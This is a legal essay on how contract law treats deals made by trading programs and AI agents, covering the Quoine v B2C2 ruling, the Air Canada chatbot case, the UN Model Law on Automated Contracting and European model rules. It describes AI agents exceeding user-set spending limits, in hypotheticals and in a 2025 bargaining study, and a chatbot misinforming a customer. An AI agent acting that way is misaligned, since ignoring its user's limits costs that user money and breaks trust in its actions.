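Regulators could write these rules because they knew who would have to follow them. Orders reach a stock exchange through its members, and the SEC could count the 1,375 brokers its rule would affect. Banks likewise stand between their customers and the payment system. By contrast, a company that runs an AI agent may not need a licence, and the agent can buy from anyone with a website.

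Banks and exchanges also kept good records. A bank statement shows when a consumer should have noticed a theft, and EU trading firms must be able to trace every order to a particular program and trader or client. An exchange can also compare a suspicious share price with one from a few minutes earlier. It is harder to tell whether an order for 4,000 towels is a mistake, because the hotel group may be about to open three hotels.

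The SEC could also estimate the worst case, which helped it justify the expense. It put the average cost of technology at $51,000 per broker initially and $47,300 a year afterwards, or about $70 million and $65 million for the industry. Knight's loss alone would have covered the industry's initial cost and about six years of upkeep. But some firms expected to pay far more, from $500,000 to over $2 million a year. The SEC replied that most brokers already had much of what they needed. It also conceded that the checks would slow orders and might limit trading by some smaller firms.

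When an AI agent shops, the bank or card company that makes the payment is the closest equivalent to a broker. Companies began writing private standards for such purchases in 2025. A card company could refuse any payment above $60 before the woman's money left her account, much as a broker blocks an order above its limit. But the card company could not easily tell that an agent had spent $55 on the wrong towels, or had accepted a contract that would cost her more later.

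## The first rulings on trading algorithms and chatbots (2017 to 2024)

Securities exchanges had rules for cancelling trades made at absurd prices. Quoine, a Singapore company that ran a cryptocurrency exchange, had posted a similar rule on its website but not made it part of its contract with traders. When its software failed in April 2017, it cancelled the resulting trades anyway, and one of the traders, B2C2, sued. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide how the law of mistake applies when two computers make a contract with nobody on either side watching. The judges knew of no earlier case on that question.

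### How B2C2 sold ether at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran an exchange that matched buyers with sellers, and it also traded there itself. Its Quoter program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place orders, so that customers always had someone to trade with. By one estimate, the program was responsible for about 98% of this kind of trading on the exchange. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. The alert that should have reported the fault was switched off. Over the next six days, traders used up most of the remaining orders.

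B2C2, an English company, traded on 15 exchanges with software that ran day and night. The software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange and would have stopped working if there were none. B2C2's director Maxime Boonen, who had written almost all of the software, therefore gave it a fallback, or "deep", price. For sales of ether, a cryptocurrency, he first chose a very high price, then lowered it to 50 bitcoin per ether, and finally to 10. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

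Late on April 19, Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral, but only because so few orders were left to calculate from. It then automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when the market rate would have brought it about 12 bitcoin. One of the customers, Pulsar Trading Capital, had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but Quoine's system did not check whether Pulsar could pay. The trial judge counted seven trades and the majority on appeal counted 13, but they agreed on the amounts.

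At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine reversed the trades that day, and B2C2 sued in May.

Under Quoine's terms, a completed order was "irreversible". Quoine relied on a risk statement, posted on its website in March 2017, which warned that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The judges held that the statement was not part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining argument was that the trades were invalid for unilateral mistake, because its customers had never meant to pay such a price.

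Judge Simon Thorley of the Singapore International Commercial Court rejected that argument in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). He declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin because its price had risen so much since the trades that this would have caused substantial hardship. He left damages for a later hearing. The Court of Appeal voted four to one to uphold his ruling on mistake in February 2020, almost three years after the trades.

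### The majority asked what the programmer knew

Under the rule from the mispriced laser printer case, Quoine had to show that B2C2 knew of the customers' mistake, or that it should have known and had behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the ether trades until they were over. If knowledge counted only at the moment of contracting, a company could escape the law of mistake by leaving its trading to a program. The legal scholars Low and Mik had pointed this out in a comment on Thorley's ruling, and thought that result could not be right.

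Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, held that the trades were contracts even though neither side had known that they would happen, or on what terms. Both sides had chosen to trade through programs, and neither had bargained for a right to check a trade before it became final. Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange just before the sale, where they would have noticed the price. Menon called this "wholly artificial", because the traders had not agreed to deal that way.

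He then considered whose knowledge mattered. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Such a program generally does only what its programmer programmed it to do, so a court can trace the output back to the person who decided on it and ask what that person knew.

The relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract is made. If Boonen had noticed on April 18 that the exchange was running out of orders because of a fault, and had left his program running to profit from it, his knowledge would have counted against B2C2.

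Low and Mik had objected that no programmer can foresee the particular mistake someone will make. Menon replied that the question is instead whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the program's offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that.

Boonen passed this test. Thorley, who had heard him give evidence, found that he had set the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. Boonen realised that somebody's error might be one cause of a sale at 10 bitcoin, but he thought such a sale unlikely and had not considered in detail how it might happen. He learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades. The majority accepted these findings, so the contracts stood.

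The majority also rejected the common law defence for a separate reason, which may matter more for AI agents. In its view, the customers had made no mistake about a term of the contract, because Quoine's system had placed orders for them at the best available price and they got that price. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. That kind of mistake does not make a contract void at common law, even if the other side knows about it. Thorley had disagreed, treating the error as one about the price.

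A user who tells an AI agent to buy towels at the best price may be in the same position as Pulsar. If the agent pays $90 a towel because it checked only one shop, the user misjudged how well the agent would search, but the agent made no mistake about the price. The majority left open whether a court could set such a contract aside in equity, the more flexible part of the law that deals with unconscionable conduct.

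### Lord Mance asked what a trader would have seen

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term, but thought equity could still help them. In his view, the court should be able to undo the trades if any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have concluded that only a fundamental error could explain them.

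Quoine wins easily on this test. Nothing had happened in the market to explain a price 250 times higher than usual. Boonen had connections to 15 exchanges and could see that, and his email showed that he blamed a breakdown as soon as he looked. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and he did not think that people who used them had agreed to be bound by an obvious malfunction. Quoine had been careless, but Mance did not consider that enough reason to give B2C2 a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars. He pointed out that the same thing could have happened without carelessness if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

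Mance also had a good objection to the programmer test. To win, Quoine had to show that Boonen knew, perhaps months earlier, that every possible sale at his fallback price would result from a mistake. The test leaves out the state of the market on the night, which is normally some of the best evidence of whether a price was a mistake. The majority's rule may also favour a programmer who gives little thought to when anyone would accept an extreme price. Menon's words "should have known" limit this advantage, but they did not help Quoine.

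The majority's best argument is certainty. B2C2's software resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that these sales should prevent a reversal, and Mance would have let courts refuse a reversal that would harm an innocent buyer. But a trading program can resell its purchases within seconds, so resales would often complicate a reversal.

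The two tests would lead to different results less often than the disagreement suggests. Suppose the hotel group's program orders 4,000 towels instead of the usual 400, and the supplier's computer accepts. Under the majority's test, the supplier's programmer had no reason to think that only a mistaken customer would place such an order, so the hotel is bound. Under Mance's test, a reasonable supplier might have been surprised by the order but would not have been sure it was an error, so the hotel is probably bound again. Mance's test helps most where there is a market price to compare with, as there was for ether.

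Menon wrote that legislation might be more appropriate if the law needed a fundamental redesign, though he did not think it did yet. UETA's drafters, by contrast, had left autonomous programs to the courts.

### When no programmer chose the price

Thorley had expected harder cases to follow. He wrote that the law would have to develop, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

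Tan (2022), in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, explained why the majority's rule might not work for such a computer. His example was a neural network that sets the price at which a company offers to trade a share. The network combines information such as the current market price and the number of shares traded, giving each a weight. If it goes on learning while in use, it keeps adjusting those weights. The same market conditions could then produce one price in March and another in June, and the network's own programmers, who would not have decided on either price, might be unable to explain why.

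Tan treated a neural network that stops learning after its training as deterministic, because in theory it always gives the same output for the same input. But the majority's reasoning does not fit that network very well either. Menon looked to the programmer because the programmer had decided on the output, and whether a program is deterministic matters only as a sign of that. Boonen typed the number 10 into his program, whereas a neural network arrives at a price through training, whether or not its weights change later. The gap in the rule is therefore probably wider than Tan suggested, and covers most AI agents.

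Suppose B2C2 had told an AI agent to keep trading and make a profit, and the agent had noticed the empty market and asked for 10 bitcoin. The engineers who trained the underlying model would never have heard of Quoine, and Boonen would not have chosen the price. If a court still applied the majority's test, it would find that nobody had the relevant knowledge, and B2C2 would keep the bitcoin however absurd the price. Mance's test would give the same result as before, because it does not depend on who chose the price or why.

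Goh Yihan advised the Court of Appeal in *Quoine* as an independent expert and later became a judge. In *The Legal Implications of Recent Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, Goh (2024) said that the court's reasoning might not apply to non-deterministic systems. He said a court could instead look to the programmer's or user's state of mind, treat the system as its operator's agent, or create a new kind of intention for machines, but he did not choose between these options.

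In his speech *Adapting Commercial Law for the Advent of AI*, Jeyaretnam (2026), the president of the Singapore International Commercial Court, suggested that Mance's approach may suit autonomous systems better. When a system has changed through learning, its programmer's state of mind may have little to do with why it made a particular contract. But he stressed that only one of the five judges had supported the approach, and that the case was about deterministic software.

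Tan preferred to adapt the existing rules. He expected actual knowledge to be very hard to prove against a company that traded through a non-deterministic system, so the mistaken party would usually have to rely on equity. He therefore considered broadening the grounds on which a court could find that the company should have known of a mistake, or had behaved unconscionably. He wanted to stop traders from using the opacity of their systems as a defence. He admitted that the article was somewhat premature, because people still supervised most neural networks in 2022.

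Dhanoa's American proposal, *Making Mistakes with Machines* (2021), starts with the party who made the mistake. Dhanoa thought the Singapore courts reached the right result but concentrated too much on the programmer. When a lawyer drafts a contract for a client, a court does not consider only what the lawyer knew. A company may also choose a ready-made trading program because it exploits other people's errors, while the programmer knows nothing about the company's plans. This criticism is a little too strong, since Menon also considered what "the person running the algorithm" learned later. But he still focused mainly on the programmer, and Boonen happened to be both the programmer and a director of the company that used his program.

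Dhanoa suggested that courts first ask whether the mistaken party had taken on the risk. The test comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. A party bears the risk of a mistake if the contract gives it that risk, or if it knew its knowledge of the facts was limited and went ahead anyway. Quoine's customers had accepted terms that made completed trades irreversible, so they would probably lose at this stage.

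Many people who use AI agents would also lose under this test. Someone who lets an agent buy supplies overnight knows that she will not see the orders first. If that alone means she accepted the risk, the test differs little from holding users responsible for everything their agents do. But a user who passes the test has an advantage under American law. The *Restatement* lets a court undo a contract for a serious mistake if enforcing it would be unconscionable, even if the other party had no reason to know of the mistake, so a judge would not have to decide what a computer, or anyone behind it, knew. Article 8 of the UN's 2024 model law offers another answer for actions that a user could not have expected.

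### Air Canada's chatbot

Contracts between trading programs usually involve companies with lawyers, but in February 2024 a Canadian small-claims tribunal ruled on a case about a chatbot that had given a grieving customer wrong information.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. But the answer linked to a page that said the airline would not consider applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights there and back for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but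 the airline did not pay.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

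Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. McKeen (2024) notes in *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* that the tribunal can hear claims of up to C$5,000. Its decisions do not bind the courts. An employee represented Air Canada, which provided neither the contract terms it relied on nor any information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have been a modern AI model, since Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a Misrepresentation by an AI Chatbot*, described the decision as an incremental step from earlier law, which had made people liable for their pre-programmed tools.

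The ruling also had a narrow legal basis. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, a tort, and did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract or changed the fare rules. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

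A company sued for negligence may have a defence. Jeyaretnam asked whether Air Canada could have won by showing that it had trained, tested and monitored the chatbot properly, even though this answer was wrong. He also asked whether a company could protect itself by warning that AI systems sometimes make things up. Rivers had no evidence that Air Canada had taken these precautions or given such a warning.

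Neither defence would necessarily work if the customer sued for breach of contract. Suppose an airline's AI agent offers a passenger a refund of half her fare if she books today, and she does. If a reasonable passenger would have taken that as a serious offer, the airline has to pay, however carefully it tested the agent. If the agent offers her a first-class seat for a dollar, the airline can argue that she must have known it was a mistake. Neither point came up in Moffatt's case, and it offers little guidance on what a company owes when its agent makes a promise.

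### An AI-run investment account

An English dispute, *Tyndaris v VWM*, could have gone further. Tyndaris, an investment manager, used an AI system called K1 to run an account for VWM, a Hong Kong investor's company. K1 used sources including news and social media to predict market movements. After the account lost money, Tyndaris sued for unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed, alleging that Tyndaris had misrepresented what the system could do.

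The case appears to have settled before trial. A judgment might have established how thoroughly a manager must understand and test a system that makes its own trading decisions. But even a full trial might have produced a narrow ruling, because much of VWM's complaint concerned what people had said to sell the service, and courts have long experience with exaggerated sales claims.

In his April 2026 speech, more than six years after the *Quoine* appeal, Jeyaretnam cited no later decision applying or departing from the majority's rule. He thought it was "surely just a matter of time" before a similar dispute arose over an AI agent.

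## The second UN model law and the European model rules (2018 to 2026)

UNCITRAL was already considering whether contract law needed new rules for AI when Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on B2C2's trades in February 2020. In July 2024, UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, its second model law to deal with contracts made by machines. This time the drafters had a leading case to study, and AI systems were in wide use. They still left most of the consequences of automated contracts to existing law and the courts.

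### From a Czech proposal to a model law

The work began in 2018, when the Czech government proposed that UNCITRAL's secretariat monitor the legal side of AI and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. UNCITRAL (2025) gives the history in its guide to the Model Law. In 2019 the secretariat suggested several topics for new rules, including whether the actions of AI systems were valid and who was liable for them. In 2022 UNCITRAL gave the subject to its working group on electronic commerce. Delegates were first to collect and revise provisions from earlier UN texts, and only then to consider new ones, so they were unlikely to start from scratch.

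The delegates discussed an imaginary "smart warehouse" that used software licensed from other companies to forecast its stock and order more from suppliers. They also discussed *Quoine v B2C2*. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group IV (Electronic Commerce)* (2022) records the observation that the Singapore judges disagreed about the law of mistake, but none of them doubted that there was a valid contract. Some delegates doubted that a comprehensive text was feasible, and many countries had not yet settled their own policies on AI.

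In January 2023 the secretariat and the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts proposals for European law, held an online meeting with people who designed and used automated systems. The working group then asked the secretariat to turn its principles into model provisions, and UNCITRAL adopted the provisions by consensus on July 11, 2024. That December the UN General Assembly recommended the text to all states in *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a resolution passed without a vote.

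### Whose action it is

Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The word "necessary" keeps a system within the definition even if somebody supervises it. The article also says that a system may be deterministic or non-deterministic, which spares a judge from having to decide, as one applying UETA would, whether the definition covers a program that chooses its own steps. UNCITRAL avoided the word "autonomous" because it might suggest that a system had a will of its own.

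Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the system did in forming it. The 2005 treaty has a similar rule, but only for contracts between businesses in different countries. Article 5 has no such limit, although consumer law and other mandatory rules take priority over it. It also protects actions that a system takes after the contract is formed, such as rejecting an insurance claim.

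Article 7 lets the parties agree on their own procedure for attributing a system's actions, for instance by accepting the rules of a trading platform. If they have not, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The 1996 text attributed it to whoever had the system programmed. UNCITRAL changed the test because many businesses now use systems that somebody else designs and runs.

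An early draft from the working group had instead attributed the output to an "operator", who controlled the system and benefited from it. Delegates objected that a hacker who took over a system might qualify, as UNCITRAL recorded in 2022. They also pointed out that a platform can keep control of a system without being a party to its customers' contracts.

The final wording avoids these problems but does not define a user. Under the guide, courts should look for the person with "the strongest link" to the action, considering factors such as who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. For an AI agent, that will usually be the customer who gave it instructions. The answer is less obvious when customers use a shopping assistant provided by an online shop, because both the shop and the customer have a strong link to the order.

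A user cannot avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. One proposal would have excused operators who had taken all reasonable measures to prevent an error. It resembled the defences that a working group reportedly suggested to UETA's drafters in the 1990s. Other delegates successfully argued that a clear rule would encourage operators to prevent errors, and that an exception for automated contracts alone would conflict with non-discrimination. But attribution does not settle who pays, because article 7 leaves the legal consequences of an action to other law, including the law of mistake.

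Article 10 prevents a party from using automation as an excuse. A seller whose software fails to ship an order has still broken the contract, and a company whose system mishandles personal data has still broken data protection law. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That argument would fail under these provisions.

### An optional rule for surprises

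Article 8 contains the main new idea. It prevents one party from relying on an action by the other party's system if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the party who wants to rely on it knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The rule covers bugs, transmission errors and outside interference, as well as surprising results from a system working as designed.

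UNCITRAL's *Report of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law* (2024) traces the idea to Lord Mance's dissent in *Quoine*, but article 8 would not necessarily have saved Quoine's customers. They would meet the first condition, since they could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price for ether. For the second, a court could ask what a reasonable person in B2C2's situation should have known. The customers win if that person is watching the market, as Mance imagined, but a person should have known much less if nobody is watching, as was the case at B2C2 that night. The guide leaves both readings open.

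Delegates disagreed sharply about the article. Some wanted to delete it because they thought it was unworkable and feared it would upset basic principles of contract law. They added that businesses usually dealt with surprises in their own agreements. Others thought it would give people more confidence in automated systems. The delegates compromised by printing it in square brackets, as an option for states that want a specific rule, because several legal systems did not accept the principle behind it.

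UNCITRAL acknowledged that article 8 departs from its usual approach of applying the same contract law however the parties make their contract. It had relied on that approach to reject other special rules, so the exception weakens its case for rejecting them. If a machine's unexpected actions are different enough to need their own rule, deciding what a company knows when it trades by machine might need one too.

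### What the drafters left out again

The working group drafted an article on state of mind, which contract law often requires courts to determine. One suggestion was to infer what a user intended or knew from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user started it, much as the *Quoine* majority had looked to the programmer's state of mind. UNCITRAL deleted the article in July 2024. Delegates said that it offered guidance instead of a rule, that parties often know little about systems run by others, and that courts could better identify the relevant facts in each case.

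This omission makes article 8 harder to apply, because the article depends on what a party knew or should have known. If a supplier's software received a suspicious order overnight, the Model Law has no rule for deciding whether the supplier knew what the order contained. Delegates had seen in 2022 that the opposite problem could arise, since a system can process far more information than a person can. A court might not want to treat a company as knowing everything in its computer's memory.

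Delegates discussed liability using the example of a system that failed to deliver goods on time. They considered presuming an operator liable if it had not met transparency standards, or making operators bear the risk of their systems. But they expected difficulty reconciling different legal traditions, and the final text allocates no liability. It also has no rules on claims between a user and the provider of a system, so a company that rents a faulty AI agent may have to pay its supplier first and then recover whatever its contract with the software company allows.

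The drafters considered requiring businesses to disclose information, for example that a customer was dealing with a machine. Supporters thought this would build trust and help people find out who was behind a system. Opponents considered it a matter for regulators and of limited use between businesses. Article 9 only preserves disclosure duties in other laws. UNCITRAL explained that a duty in the Model Law itself would have created separate contract rules for people and machines.

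An early principle would also have required operators to ensure that their systems complied with the law. Delegates could not agree whether this created a new duty or repeated existing ones. They replaced it with Article 10 once they had shifted their attention from operators, who might not be parties to the contract, to the parties themselves.

UNCITRAL had good reason to be cautious because its members have very different laws on mistake and liability, and few states would have adopted a text that conflicted with many of them. But it had also accepted that AI systems can be hard to explain and that their output can be hard to trace to anyone's intention. Courts will therefore have to apply the old rules to evidence that may be much worse than in *Quoine*, where the programmer could explain in court why he had chosen his price.

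### An order for 5,000 cartridges

Suppose an accounting firm rents an AI agent from a software company and tells it to buy 500 printer cartridges at no more than $40 each. Overnight, the agent bargains with a supplier's sales software and orders 5,000 cartridges at $62 each. The firm was willing to spend at most $20,000 and now has a bill for $310,000. Nobody at the firm or the supplier saw the order before the supplier's software accepted it.

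Under UETA, the AI agent probably counts as an electronic agent. If so, the two programs could make a contract, and the order would be the firm's own act despite the $40 limit. Section 10 does not help the firm, because the companies had not agreed on a way to check for errors, and no individual made a mistake while dealing with the supplier's software.

The firm's remaining option is the law of mistake, where the result is hard to predict. The firm can at least identify a false belief, that its agent would keep to the limits. The supplier will answer that the firm misjudged its own tool and accepted that risk by letting it buy unsupervised. If the court rejects that answer, it could undo the contract because the supplier had reason to know of the mistake, or because enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

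In a state that had enacted the Model Law without article 8, the firm would be in much the same position, but the result would take less argument to establish. The agent clearly counts as an automated system, the lack of human review does not invalidate the contract, and the order counts as the firm's because the firm is the user, whoever built the agent. Whether the firm can escape the contract because of the mistake then depends on national law.

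A German court might compare the firm to the retailer with the mispriced laptop, because in both cases a person chose the right figure and software then used a different one. The firm might then be able to rescind the contract if it compensated the supplier, whereas a court in Singapore would ask what the supplier knew.

Article 8 would give the firm a defence if it showed that it could not reasonably have expected the order, even if nobody had held a false belief. The firm had set clear limits, and the agent exceeded the quantity limit tenfold and the price limit by more than half. The supplier might argue that everyone knows AI agents sometimes ignore instructions, especially if the software company's terms include a warning. UNCITRAL accepts that information about a system can be relevant, but doubts that it will be decisive if users cannot easily understand it. A court should be wary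 of the supplier's argument, because article 8 is aimed mainly at unpredictable systems and would rarely protect anyone if a system's unpredictability were enough to defeat the defence.

The firm must also show that the supplier knew, or should have known, that the order was unexpected. If the firm is a new customer and $62 is the supplier's usual price, the firm cannot rely on article 8, because nothing about the order looks wrong. If the firm has ordered 500 cartridges every quarter for years, a court could decide that the supplier should have checked, although the firm might have been stocking up for new offices. The firm's case is strongest if the agent revealed its limit while bargaining, for example by writing that it could not pay more than $40. A reasonable person who read that message and then the order would probably have realised that something was wrong.

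The article would matter particularly in a country like Singapore, because a firm relying on it would not have to show that the supplier had acted unfairly or that the mistake concerned a term of the contract.

It also leaves some problems unsolved. If the supplier cannot rely on the order, the firm does not owe $310,000, but it does not get 500 cartridges at $40 either, because the supplier never agreed to that. Unlike the 2005 treaty's rule on typing errors, the article does not require prompt notice. If the price of cartridges rose to $80 the following week, the firm might try to enforce an order it would otherwise have disowned, which is close to the advantage Kerr criticised in the Roman law on slaves.

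Parties can also exclude article 8 by agreement. A supplier could do this with one sentence in its standard terms, and the firm's agent might accept it without notifying anyone. The firm could then argue that the acceptance was itself unexpected, and a court would have to decide whether article 8 applies to an agreement to exclude article 8.

### The European Law Institute's rules for consumers and businesses

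The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* go further than the UN text. They cover how companies should design AI applications that make contracts for consumers, the contracts under which companies supply these assistants, the contracts the assistants make, and suppliers' liability to third parties. Smaller businesses have lighter duties. The institute's members adopted the rules on April 15, 2025, after about three years of work, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025).

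The UN drafters had left out liability and the relationship between user and provider. If a woman's AI assistant buys ten jackets instead of one, the Model Law deals only with her contract with the shop. The institute's rules also deal with her contract with the company that supplied the assistant, and with what that company might owe to outsiders such as the shop. The institute could cover more partly because it was building on EU consumer law, whereas UNCITRAL had to write for very different legal systems. But the institute's rules have no legal force unless legislators adopt them.

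For businesses, the institute is working with UNCITRAL on a set of contract terms. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) expected legislation to take time and offered the terms as a more immediate solution. The institute had not approved their draft of May 28, 2026. Two companies could include the terms in a framework agreement for their future dealings, as users of electronic data interchange did with the American Bar Association's model agreement in 1990. A platform could also put them in its rules for buyers and sellers.

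The companies would specify which automated systems they may use, for example by listing them or setting technical requirements. They would also promise that their systems' settings match the limits in the contract. Under one version, a company that uses an unapproved system is responsible for everything the system does and must compensate the other side for any loss.

Each company would bear the legal effects of what its own system does, but the parties could choose among four exceptions for an "unexpected outcome". The first releases the user. The second lets the user object promptly and ask the other party for a release, which helps little if the other party wants the sale. The third releases the user but requires prompt notice of whether the user rejects or accepts the outcome. The fourth also requires prompt notice, and a user who fails to give it remains bound. The last two would reduce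 the opportunity that article 8 gives the firm to wait and see what happens to the price of cartridges.

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner also offer three definitions of an unexpected outcome, and the choice between them could decide who pays. Suppose the accounting firm told its agent to buy 500 cartridges at $40, but the agent orders 900 at the supplier's list price of $62. The firm's framework agreement allows orders of up to 1,000 at list price. If an outcome is unexpected only when it falls outside the limits in the contract, the firm has to pay. If the test is what the parties could reasonably have expected, the firm probably still has to pay. If the test is whether the agent departed from the limits its user set, the firm can argue that the order was unexpected.

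Under the third definition, the supplier could lose a sale because of an instruction it had never seen. That could not happen under Article 8, which requires that the supplier at least had reason to know the firm did not expect the order. The terms are supposed to reflect the substance of the Model Law, but this version favors the buyer much more. A careful supplier would refuse it, but a small one dealing with a large customer might not be able to.

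Like the earlier trading partner agreements, a framework agreement binds only the companies that have signed it, but an AI agent that searches the web for the cheapest cartridges may well choose a supplier the firm has never heard of. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, the project runs until March 2027 and will also cover consumer contracts.

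### The European Commission's study and the states' response

The European Commission has considered bringing the UN text into EU law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*, reported that a discussion paper for an October 2025 meeting listed this as an option, along with recommendations or voluntary contract terms. The Commission also ordered research into the market and existing law. The Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts* lists the resulting study of "AI enabled autonomous contracting", dated November 18, 2025. It describes the underlying problem as how to apply contract laws designed for humans to transactions with or between AI systems.

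So far the Commission has pursued the voluntary option. In July 2026 a group of academics, lawyers and business representatives began helping it write model contract terms and advice on choosing an AI contracting system, mainly for smaller companies. The Commission has invited other businesses to comment at webinars on December 9 and 10, 2026, and the European Law Institute is due to speak at the first.

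The Commission had also looked at automated contracting when it reviewed consumer law, before it planned a Digital Fairness Act. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission warned that automated tools might make contracts their users had not consented to. Some traders might therefore block such tools or insist on the user's explicit consent. Neither UNCITRAL's Model Law nor a contract between two businesses would stop a shop from refusing to deal with a consumer's agent.

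Europeans disagree about whether they need legislation on automated contracting. MediaLaws' *Automated Contracting in Europe* describes a conference in Münster in January 2025 where some scholars wanted clear EU rules and others thought existing law, such as the German Civil Code, was enough. Representatives of smaller businesses complained that they were still struggling with recent EU laws. There were few court cases to settle the argument. One explanation was that the ordinary rules already worked, and another was that businesses preferred to resolve disputes informally or by arbitration. If the second explanation is right, judges may seldom get to answer the questions UNCITRAL has left to them.

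The Model Law would change little for some countries. Kern reports in *From Code to Consent* that most German legal writers already treat an AI system as its user's tool. They reason that a user who puts the system to work shows a general intention to make contracts through it, which is close to the reasoning in UETA's comments. Under the United Arab Emirates' own law on trading through modern technology, a business is responsible for what its technology does.

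Differences between national laws matter more when the parties are in different countries. In Kern's example, a buyer's AI system orders parts from a foreign seller. The order is valid under the buyer's law, but the seller's law does not treat an autonomous system's statements as binding. Under rules in force in the EU and elsewhere, the seller may be able to rely on its own law to deny that it agreed. Article 5 would remove that argument if the seller's country had enacted it.

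States appear to have been slow to enact UNCITRAL's Model Law on automated contracting. Nearly two years after its adoption, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner still described such legislation as something for the future because legislators had more urgent priorities. Some Commonwealth countries may find it easier to enact. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a ready-made statute intended to help them adopt the newer UN texts, including this one.

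## What AI agents do in practice and the first disputes about them (2025 to 2026)

Article 8 of the UN's 2024 model law protects users only from actions they could not reasonably have expected. A court applying it would need some idea of how often AI agents ignore their instructions. Researchers began to measure this in 2025. Amazon sued the maker of a shopping agent the same year.

### Agents that broke their budgets

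In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain with one another over 50 real products. The models ranged from GPT-3.5, already old by then, to o3, one of OpenAI's strongest at the time. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five budgets per product, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations.

Both sides knew the retail price of the car, house or electronic device they were discussing. The seller also had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget between 20% below wholesale and 20% above retail. The researchers told the buyer to get the lowest price it could, to accept only deals within its budget, and not to reveal the budget unless necessary.

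Every model sometimes agreed to pay more than its budget, and every model sometimes sold below cost.

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
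| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The buyer agents overspent only when the user's budget was below the retail price, so the risk for those users was higher than these averages. The o3 model won the largest discounts but exceeded its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini, which closed relatively few deals.

Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, cites worse figures from an unnamed study of phone purchases. Agents in that study exceeded the budget 10% of the time, and nearly 20% when the budget was mid-range. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, only the smaller Qwen model had an overall rate above 10%.

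Article 8 is hard to apply to an agent that fails 2% or 3% of the time, because what a party can reasonably expect depends on how often it uses the agent. A woman who sends an agent to buy one car can reasonably expect it to respect her limit. A company that places 1,000 orders a month through the same agent should expect 20 or 30 to go wrong. If the agent made the same mistake for both, the woman would probably have the better defence.

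Some buyers also knew the retail price and still paid more, mostly when they had a large budget. The seller asked how much the buyer could spend, the buyer answered, and the seller then quoted a price close to that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this mistake. But on average buyers bargained less hard when they had more money, and their discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest.

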